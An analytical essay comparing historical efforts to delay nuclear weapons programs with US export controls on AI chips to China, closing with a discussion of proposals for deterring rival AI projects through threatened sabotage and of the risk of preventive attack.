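| Iran deal, 2015 | Breakout time of about a year, up from two to three months, until 2019 | No clear change | Much more, until 2021 | Enrichment, under limits that would expire | No follow-on agreement | Breakout time of about a week by 2025 |
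| Strikes on Iran, 2025–26 | About six months, by US estimates | More open talk of a bomb, no known decision | Much less | Uranium enriched to 60%, perhaps hidden centrifuges | Talks, so far without a settlement | Open |

### What separates the cases

These cases differ most in which routes to a bomb stayed open, and the length of the delay does not explain their outcomes. North Korea made no new plutonium for eight years, longer than the five or so years of delay that Israel could expect from bombing Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, yet North Korea now has about 60 warheads and Syria has none. Syria had no remaining route that it could build without outside help, whereas North Korea kept its fuel rods and acquired centrifuges, and Iraq turned to enrichment.

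Taiwan is a partial exception. It returned to the plutonium route in the 1980s, and the United States stopped it with help from an informant inside the nuclear institute. A country can still be stopped when a route to the bomb is open, if another state watches it closely and has leverage over its government.

How much outsiders could see of a nuclear program depended mostly on how they chose to delay it. Agreements and pressure on allies brought inspectors in, though often only to the places the agreement named. The bombing of Osirak pushed Iraq's work to sites that nobody inspected, and the 2025 bombing led to inspectors losing access to Iran's enrichment plants. The bombing of Al Kibar was an exception because Syria had already hidden that reactor from inspectors.

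The cases also differ in what anyone did with the time. The American official Christopher Ford (2019), in *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education*, defended delay as a way to let other policies work, but said that governments then have to answer "Time for what?" One of his examples is South Africa, which had built only a handful of bombs when its white minority government gave way, and then dismantled them. Nonproliferation policy had not stopped the program, but he hopes it helped keep it small until political change ended it.

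South Korea and Taiwan are the only cases in which the government that delayed the nuclear program also used the delay to end it. Unplanned events ended the Iraqi program and made a new Syrian reactor nearly impossible. The method used in South Korea and Taiwan is hard to repeat with Iran and North Korea, because their present governments do not rely on American protection.

The resolve column is the least certain. Iraq is the only case with much testimony from the people who ran the program, and they had reasons to blame Israel for the program. For the other cases, resolve is inferred from what the government did next. Iran's move to 60% enrichment in 2021, for example, could as easily have been a bargaining tactic as a sign of determination.

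### The arithmetic of delay

A simple calculation shows why a change in resolve can matter as much as the time gained. Suppose a program will produce a bomb in T years unless something else ends it first, such as a new government or a bargain. If the chance of that is h in each year, the chance that the program ends in time is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With T at five years and h at 5%, this comes to 23%. Now suppose a delay measure doubles the time to ten years. If h stays at 5%, the chance rises to 40%. But if the measure also makes the government more determined, so that h falls to 2%, the chance is only 18%, and the bomb is more likely than it was without the measure, though it would come later. Doubling the time helps to prevent the bomb only if h stays above about 2.5%, roughly half its original value.

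Extra years without a bomb are a benefit even if the state eventually gets one. The table accounts for this separately by listing the average number of years, out of the next twenty, that the state would be armed. All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a state never gives up a bomb once it has one.

| | Years to a bomb | Yearly chance of ending | Chance the program ends first | Armed years out of 20 |
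|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 | 5% | 23% | 11.6 |
| Long delay, same resolve | 10 | 5% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Long delay, harder resolve | 10 | 2% | 18% | 8.2 |
| Short delay, harder resolve | 6 | 2% | 11% | 12.4 |

The long delay that hardens resolve makes a bomb more likely, but over twenty years it still reduces the time the country is armed by more than three years. With these numbers, total armed time would stay lower than with no delay for about a century. A one-year delay that hardens resolve as much also makes a bomb more likely, but it keeps total armed time lower for only about thirteen years, so by year twenty the total is higher than with no delay. The risk of provoking a government therefore matters most for measures that gain little time, such as the strikes on Iran if the US estimate of six months is right.

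A measure that drives a program into secrecy can also lower h, even if the leader wants the bomb no more than before, because outsiders are less likely to find and stop the program.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans charts how long each dedicated weapons program lasted, which gives a very rough figure for h. The ten programs that began in 1970 or later lasted about 159 years in total, and six of them were abandoned, a rate of just under 4% a year. Leaving out the endings in Iraq and Syria, where force played a large part, gives 2.5%. These are averages over very different governments, whose programs lasted from six years in Syria to 33 in Libya. They also overstate the chance that an old program will be abandoned, because the governments most likely to quit have already done so. Nobody could measure a fall in h from 5% to 2% in a single country.

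### Do attacks delay programs?

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, whose list of attacks Bas and Coe used to test their model, ran two studies of their own. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examines when states attack nuclear facilities. It covers the known strikes between 1941 and 2000 and the cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but did not carry one out. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that an attack was much more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for violent conflict, nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the calculation but not the way Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

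In their other study, they examined what 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 achieved. Peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombers often missed or did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that worked came long before the target country was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

The finding about peacetime attacks depends partly on how one judges Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes as of January 2012, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. If the Osirak raid sped up Iraq's nuclear program, the raid on Syria is the only success.

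The same article applied both studies to Iran. It argued that an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had no history of open war. It also argued that an attack would achieve little, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have hidden others and could rebuild without foreign suppliers. The forecast failed when the attack came in 2025, but the reasoning behind it held up reasonably well, since Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory directly the year before. The doubts about what bombing would achieve look sound so far, since Iran's enriched uranium probably survived.

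Ariel Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, compared attacks with other policies, using data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. Lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective at getting a state to roll back its program. Coercive policies sometimes worked too, but they carried the greatest risk of speeding the program up. Petrovics counts even a small step away from a weapon as rollback, a much lower bar than giving up the bomb. She also writes that Syria redoubled its efforts after 2007, but inspectors' findings in 2026 do not support this.

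### Why later programs took longer

All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons programs before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that followed, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years. Programs slowed down even though the technology was getting easier to master.

In *Botching the Bomb*, an article based on his book, Hymans (2012) blames bad management. Building a bomb requires many scientists to work carefully and cooperate, and they do this best when politicians leave technical decisions to them. Most of the later programs belonged to states with weak institutions, whose rulers relied on threats and bribes. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one.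 Kamil gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

If Hymans is right, much of the delay that outsiders count as a success would have happened without their efforts. He thinks the treaty system cannot explain the slowdown, because it had little enforcement power until the 1990s and programs had begun to slow at least twenty years earlier. He also thinks attacks help the ruler they target. After the Osirak raid, Iraqi scientists worked with more determination than Saddam's threats had ever produced. In the arithmetic, a strike could then shorten T as well as lower h.

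Two of the reviews of Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) raise serious problems. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still achieved little. Iraq was short of skilled people and industrial capacity, which would have slowed even a well-run program. Kampani also asks why the same government succeeded with chemical weapons and missiles. Fuhrmann argues that Hymans dismisses a rival explanation, the leader's determination, based on a few cases. The speed of the American program is hard to explain without the Second World War.

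Iran fits the theory poorly. Hymans expected mismanagement to hold it back, but by 2025 its breakout time had fallen to about a week. It had no weapon, but according to US intelligence its leaders had not ordered one. Bad management may explain the failures in Iraq and Libya better than it predicts what a state with decades of practice can do.

### Export controls and decisions about pace

Denying a program what it needs to buy can also delay it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by the physicist Scott Kemp, argues that this no longer works well against centrifuges. Nearly every state can build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control, and a plant that uses it is very hard to detect. Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programs, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with few technical or human resources. In an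 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp's claim is about what a state could do with a simpler centrifuge, so it is consistent with Iran's shortage of special steel for the IR-1, because Iran had chosen a design that needed the steel. He accepts that controls hold back better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Controls can also add to the problems of a state that runs research badly, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya bought everything Abdul Qadeer Khan's network offered, and inspectors later found much of it still in the packing crates. Controls may therefore work best against the programs most likely to fail anyway.

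Most countries that mastered centrifuges never built a bomb. Kemp concludes that policy should address the reasons states want one. His evidence supports that, but it also shows that cutting declared capacity may gain less time than it once did, because a state that can build a small plant in secret still has a route to a bomb.

Lisa Koch's *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) examines the leaders who set a program's pace. Her statistical models cover every known weapons program and treat each one as a series of decisions to speed up or slow down. Pakistan sped up twice in the 1970s, then slowed down in 1989, when its leaders thought they could already deter an attack. Koch has since argued that international constraints tightened from 1965 and again from 1975, and that they affect how leaders weigh the drawbacks of going faster. On that view, a blocked purchase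 holds up one part of the work and also gives a leader who sees little progress for the money a reason to slow the program further.

Koch finds that an outside threat makes a government more likely to start a nuclear program but has much less to do with whether it later accelerates, which gives some reason to doubt that a strike will speed a program up. Governments accelerated more often when their nuclear agencies were independent, and less often when the military had more power. In Iraq, though, the separate nuclear organization that Saddam created after the raid may be the kind of agency that pushes a program forward. Leaders make these decisions in secret and the results appear years later, so the dates in any such dataset are partly guesswork.

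### Selection and small numbers

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, four countries without nuclear weapons had their nuclear programs attacked up to 2007. None of the four, Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, has built a nuclear weapon. Governments also seriously considered attacking China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa before those countries had an arsenal, but held back, and all six built nuclear weapons.

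These lists make attacks look certain to work because attackers choose targets they expect to be able to destroy without unacceptable consequences. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it expected the military consequences of an attack to be too severe, and a state that can inflict such consequences is often better placed to finish a bomb. The working paper *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) found that fear of retaliation does not generally deter attackers, but the Chinese and North Korean cases suggest that it sometimes does.

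Selection can also hide the success of sanctions. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions look ineffective because the threat works best on states that never start a program. Governments that depend on American trade and protection hold back, so those that go ahead and are sanctioned are mostly the ones sanctions hurt least. South Korea fits this argument, since it gave in once Washington threatened its loans and its alliance. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, critics said he had neglected the countries that supply nuclear technology. Coe added that Miller had left out the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the bomb from spreading.

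Matthew Kroenig has made a similar claim for bombing. He argued after the American strikes of 2025 that other leaders would hesitate to start a weapons program, according to The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, which rejects the idea. Those leaders might hesitate, but they might also learn to hide and disperse their plants, as Iran probably did after Osirak. A table of countries that already had programs does not show either effect.

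The lists of attacks and failed programs are incomplete. Doreen Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* uses a dataset of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they became more common, although few governments openly admit to them. Failed programs are easy to miss too. The list Hymans uses leaves out Taiwan, and he removed Argentina and added Yugoslavia after studying both himself. With only ten programs since 1970, reclassifying one failure as a success would raise the success rate by ten percentage points.

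Seven cases are too few to establish what caused the outcomes, especially since three of them involve Iran. Sabotage, a deal and two wars each left Iran's program in a different state for the next. In South Korea, Taiwan and Syria, several explanations fit each outcome.

The column for time gained has its own bias, because analysts tend to expect bombs too soon. Hymans reports that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian nuclear weapon by 2000, and that later ones moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Any measure taken against Iran in those years could have appeared to cause a delay that was partly forecasting error. The nine years listed for Taiwan, from 1979 to 1988, rest on a CIA estimate of the same kind.

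## Export controls on AI chips as a delay on China

Since October 2022 the United States has also tried to slow China's development of AI by restricting its access to the best AI chips and to the machines that make them. These chips provide most of the compute (processing power) that developers use to train and run AI systems. The controls have not stopped China from building advanced AI. People disagree about by how many months they have delayed China, and whether the delay is worth the boost the controls give to China's own chip industry.

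### A lead with no target

In the 2015 talks with Iran, American negotiators aimed for a breakout time of one year. The chip controls have no such target. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose of the controls as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day.

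The Trump administration has at times set a lower bar. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, allowed some chip sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A government with that aim can sell its rival many chips as long as it keeps more and better ones for itself, whereas one that wants the largest possible lead would sell none. American policy has moved back and forth between these two positions.

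### Four years of rules and reversals

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, then designed slower versions for China that fell just below the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to those versions. It relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking tools and computing again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

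The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The January 2026 rule went much further by having officials consider applications to sell China the far more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The new ceiling was a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold of 4,800. An exporter could send China one chip for every two of the same model it had shipped to American users, and an independent US laboratory had to test samples first. The government collected a 25% tariff by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

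Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing was also rationing imports, and it didn't let the first H200s through to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent until August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

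Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It announced the halt on 17 November, a week after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down.

Two days later a stricter rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters anywhere in the world now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China. Fewer than 600 chips at the January ceiling would exceed that. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. Much of the rule's effect is still to come, because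 data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Kessler had been working to speed up sales, so the announcement suggests that officials still disagreed about how much of a delay they wanted.

### How far behind China is

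Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading US models (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI also used tests that developers had not seen. On one, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%.

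To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method from research on school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. Eight months of progress at the recent pace therefore makes a large difference in ability.

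Other measures of the gap between American and Chinese AI varied considerably during 2026. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a figure based on Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of benchmark scores, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a still smaller figure in the autumn. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one coding comparison and prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, a British and American government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the same model well behind at hacking. By December the company Artificial Analysis had no Chinese model in its top ten, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI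 entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng.

| Date (2026) | Source | What it compared | Best Chinese model | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | Top benchmark scores | 6% behind | – |
| July | UK AISI and CAISI | Average progress through a 32-step simulated cyberattack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| October | China Daily | Model performance | About 3% behind | – |
| December | Artificial Analysis | Index of general ability | 47 | 65 |

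A 3% gap and an eight-month gap can both be accurate, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test, even if one model is much better at harder work. Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October by adding real software projects and more private questions. The Kimi model that now ranks twelfth ranked fourth under the old version, so some of the apparent widening of the gap since the summer comes from the new test. Qi nevertheless thinks the new version measures something more important.

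*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Epoch AI put the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind in the first part of 2026. That figure is only a rough guide to China's position, because not every open-weight model is Chinese. Most of the year's evidence suggests a gap of four to nine months, and the larger figures are more likely for long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

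### How much of the gap the controls explain

Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on high-end chips. Money has since become even easier to find. Investors valued Z.ai, another developer, at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. In *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) still described a shortage of high-end compute as a bottleneck for the country's models.

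Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for particular models show the difference in scale. Its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. The last column is Epoch's index of general capability.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
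| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came close to Grok 4 in capability with less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated training compute. A chip shortage would be expected to produce such small figures for Chinese models, but it evidently reduced their capability much less than their compute. The figures also leave out the compute used for experiments and for serving customers. A shortage there could slow a developer down without reducing the size of its training runs.

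The delay from export controls is only the part of China's gap with the United States that the controls caused. If China trails by eight months but would have trailed by four with all the chips it wanted, the controls delayed it by four months. They caused no delay if it would have trailed by eight months anyway because American companies started earlier and spent more. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran also depended on how quickly Iran would have progressed without it.

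Changes in the gap during 2026 do not show how large the delay is. The gap narrowed in June and July, when very few H200s had reached China, so legal sales of that chip cannot explain the narrowing. The November rule cannot explain the lower Chinese ranking in December, because the Kimi model in question came out before the rule. A new release on either side can move the gap by months, while a change in chip supply takes time to affect finished models. A delay of a few months seems plausible, given how consistently Chinese developers have had to work with less compute, but the evidence does not support a confident figure.

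### Smuggling, renting and copying

Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, according to Axios. They have also rented chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

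It is disputed whether such rentals were always legal. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China. The November rule makes further claims about the legal status of past rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting loopholes in the controls for years.

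Renting chips abroad shortens the delay but leaves the United States with some control. Washington can cut off a Chinese company that trains its models in a Malaysian data center, as it began to do in November, but not one that uses smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

Developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this using millions of exchanges with American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts do not think this fully explains China's progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*). Distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because it requires a better model to learn from.

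Efficiency explains the rest. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. A chip shortage gives developers a strong reason to find such savings, so the controls may have produced some of them. But Chinese developers publish much of their work, and American companies can apply the same methods to far more chips. If one side has ten times the other's compute and both double their efficiency, its effective compute is still ten times the other's.

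### What Beijing wanted before 2022

China began building its own chip industry long before the export controls, although critics say the controls pushed it to do so, much as some scholars say the Osirak raid pushed Iraq into a secret weapons program. China's government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was already making 7-nanometer-class chips by the summer of 2022, a few months before the first rule.

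The controls probably increased China's effort to make its own chips. Its second chip fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, and its third, in 2024, had 344 billion (about $47 billion). The increase from the second fund to the third was larger than the increase from the first to the second, in both yuan and percentage terms. American policy had influenced the second fund too, since Washington had put the electronics company Huawei on a trade blacklist five months earlier. China would have wanted its own chips without the controls, but it might have spent less on them and been slower to use them.

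Demand may have changed more than funding did. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a domestic chip when it could buy a better one from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who had no alternative. By August 2026 Chinese chips had come to dominate the home market, according to James, and Beijing was holding back imports that Washington had approved. The domestic chips are still not good enough to end the shortage, according to 钛媒体. The restrictions on chipmaking tools are a likely reason, since they limit how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make and how good those chips are. If so, the tool controls may matter for longer than the chip controls, which affect only what China can buy from abroad.

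### What a temporary lead is worth

Supporters of the controls argue that they do not need to last, because a lead of even a few months could be decisive if it comes at the right time, which may be soon. Qi thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, may be one reason American companies have pulled ahead again.

Suppose an American company is eight months ahead when its AI systems become good enough to triple the speed of its research. By the time a Chinese company reaches the same point, the American one will have made as much progress as two years would have brought at the old pace. If the Chinese company then speeds up just as much, it will still be eight months behind in calendar time. But running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes a great deal of compute, so a company short of chips would probably speed up less and fall further behind.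 On this view, the controls matter more in the next few years than they have so far.

Critics doubt that such a lead is very useful, and they worry about what the United States gives up for it. Washington can threaten to withhold chips from Chinese companies that depend on American ones, but each year of controls leaves fewer such companies. Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", though he also had a commercial interest in selling there. A JPMorganChase report describes the United States as concentrating on the most capable models, while China focuses more on using AI widely. If the benefits come mostly from wide use, a few months' lead at the frontier is worth less, although a shortage of chips would slow wide use too.

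Beijing's rationing of the H200 complicates the arguments both for and against export controls. China turned down many of the chips it could have bought, which counts against the hope that renewed sales would keep it dependent. Critics of the controls can reply that by then Beijing had learned from four years of changing American rules not to rely on foreign chips. To make their case, they would have to show that China's chip industry is further along than its earlier plans would have taken it, and that Beijing would have stayed dependent if Washington had kept selling. Supporters would have to show that Chinese models would be closer to the frontier without the controls, and that somebody is making good use of the time gained.

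So far the United States has used the time mainly to speed up its own AI development. Its companies have put huge sums into data centers and larger models. The government has also learned to monitor Chinese AI, and can now test a leading Chinese model within a week of its release. But there is no agreed answer for AI to the question Christopher Ford asked about delaying nuclear programs, "Time for what?" Axios reported in July that the administration was caught between stricter safety rules, which could slow American companies while China caught up, and looser ones, which could allow the release of dangerous capabilities.

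An eight-month lead could in principle allow several months of extra safety testing, but no single company can use it that way because its closest competitors are also American. In the December ranking, Anthropic's best model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one but only three ahead of the best from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic held back a model for eight months, an American rival would almost certainly overtake it before a Chinese one did. Using the lead for safety would require a government rule or an agreement that bound all the leading American companies.

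## Sabotage threats, agreed limits and breakout time for AI

Chip controls slow a rival by denying it supplies. Some researchers expect governments to go further and threaten to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. Others want the United States and China to agree on limits and let inspectors check them. Both groups borrow ideas from nuclear policy, including breakout time, but AI differs from uranium in ways that affect how long a delay can last.

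### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now head of AI at Meta) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They define "superintelligence" as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarize the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with a big enough lead in AI could turn it into an insurmountable advantage over all others. No great power would accept that, so a capable rival would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger its survival. If both sides expect this, neither tries to gain such an advantage.

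Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical damage to data centers.

A government can deter a rival with such a threat only if it knows roughly how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal implies. A satellite can find a data center but can't show how good the model inside it is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests China would know a lot anyway, because its intelligence services are capable and American developers' security is probably too weak to keep them out. But it also notes that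 influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to threaten sabotage, even if it knows how far its rival has got.

The government also has to know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction had a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and no single event marks a bid for dominance. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, so it must rely on a forecast.

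MIRI also doubts that sabotage could deny a state much progress, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence would slow AI but not stop it permanently. If a saboteur destroys half the chips in a data center, the next training run takes twice as long. The victim's government could shorten that delay by taking over chips that companies were using for something else. As with Stuxnet, the delay could be much shorter than the damage would lead people to expect.

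The remaining worry is that threats of sabotage could escalate. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, a rival will be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that great powers will be tempted to sabotage whether or not anyone approves, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into a stable deterrent. The original proposal included clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centers built far from cities, and transparency about what happens inside them. These measures address the objections, but transparency would require each government to let its main rival look into its data centers. Without that access the visibility problem would remain, and two governments that could arrange it would already have much of what they need to agree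 on limits.

Other writers would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the research organization RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against whatever rivals develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

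### Who would have a motive to attack

In the bargaining model, a state attacks when it expects a large, rapid shift in power toward a rival that cannot compensate it for the loss. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could create such a shift. They consider how large and sudden the shift would be, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

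They conclude that the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

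James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, thinks the fear behind such an attack is mistaken. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state with AGI could dominate a nuclear-armed rival only by destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike or blocking nearly all of them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A state facing a near-perfect missile defense could smuggle bombs in instead. Fearon's example is North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade even though the US economy and arsenal are vastly larger.

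If Fearon is right, the shift in power between the United States and China from one of them getting AGI first would be much smaller than the losses from a war between them. In the bargaining model, the declining state never attacks in that case.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain a disarming first strike has the same motive to act as one who is right. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have good reason to oversell it.

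Mueller thinks major wars will remain the easiest attacks to deter, since their consequences are so obvious. He worries more about small covert attacks, because they can be cheap and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible, which weakens any threat to retaliate. He also thinks China might not want to stop American progress. It might prefer to let American companies do the research, then steal the results and put them to better use.

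Experts also disagree about whether slowing the race would make an attack less likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody is sure what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, slowing everyone down would prolong the period when miscalculation is likely.

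Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading data centers out and hardening them, so that an attack would achieve less. Under MAIM, however, each side has to leave its projects open to sabotage. Mueller notes that the United States would find that difficult because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

### Breakout time under an agreement

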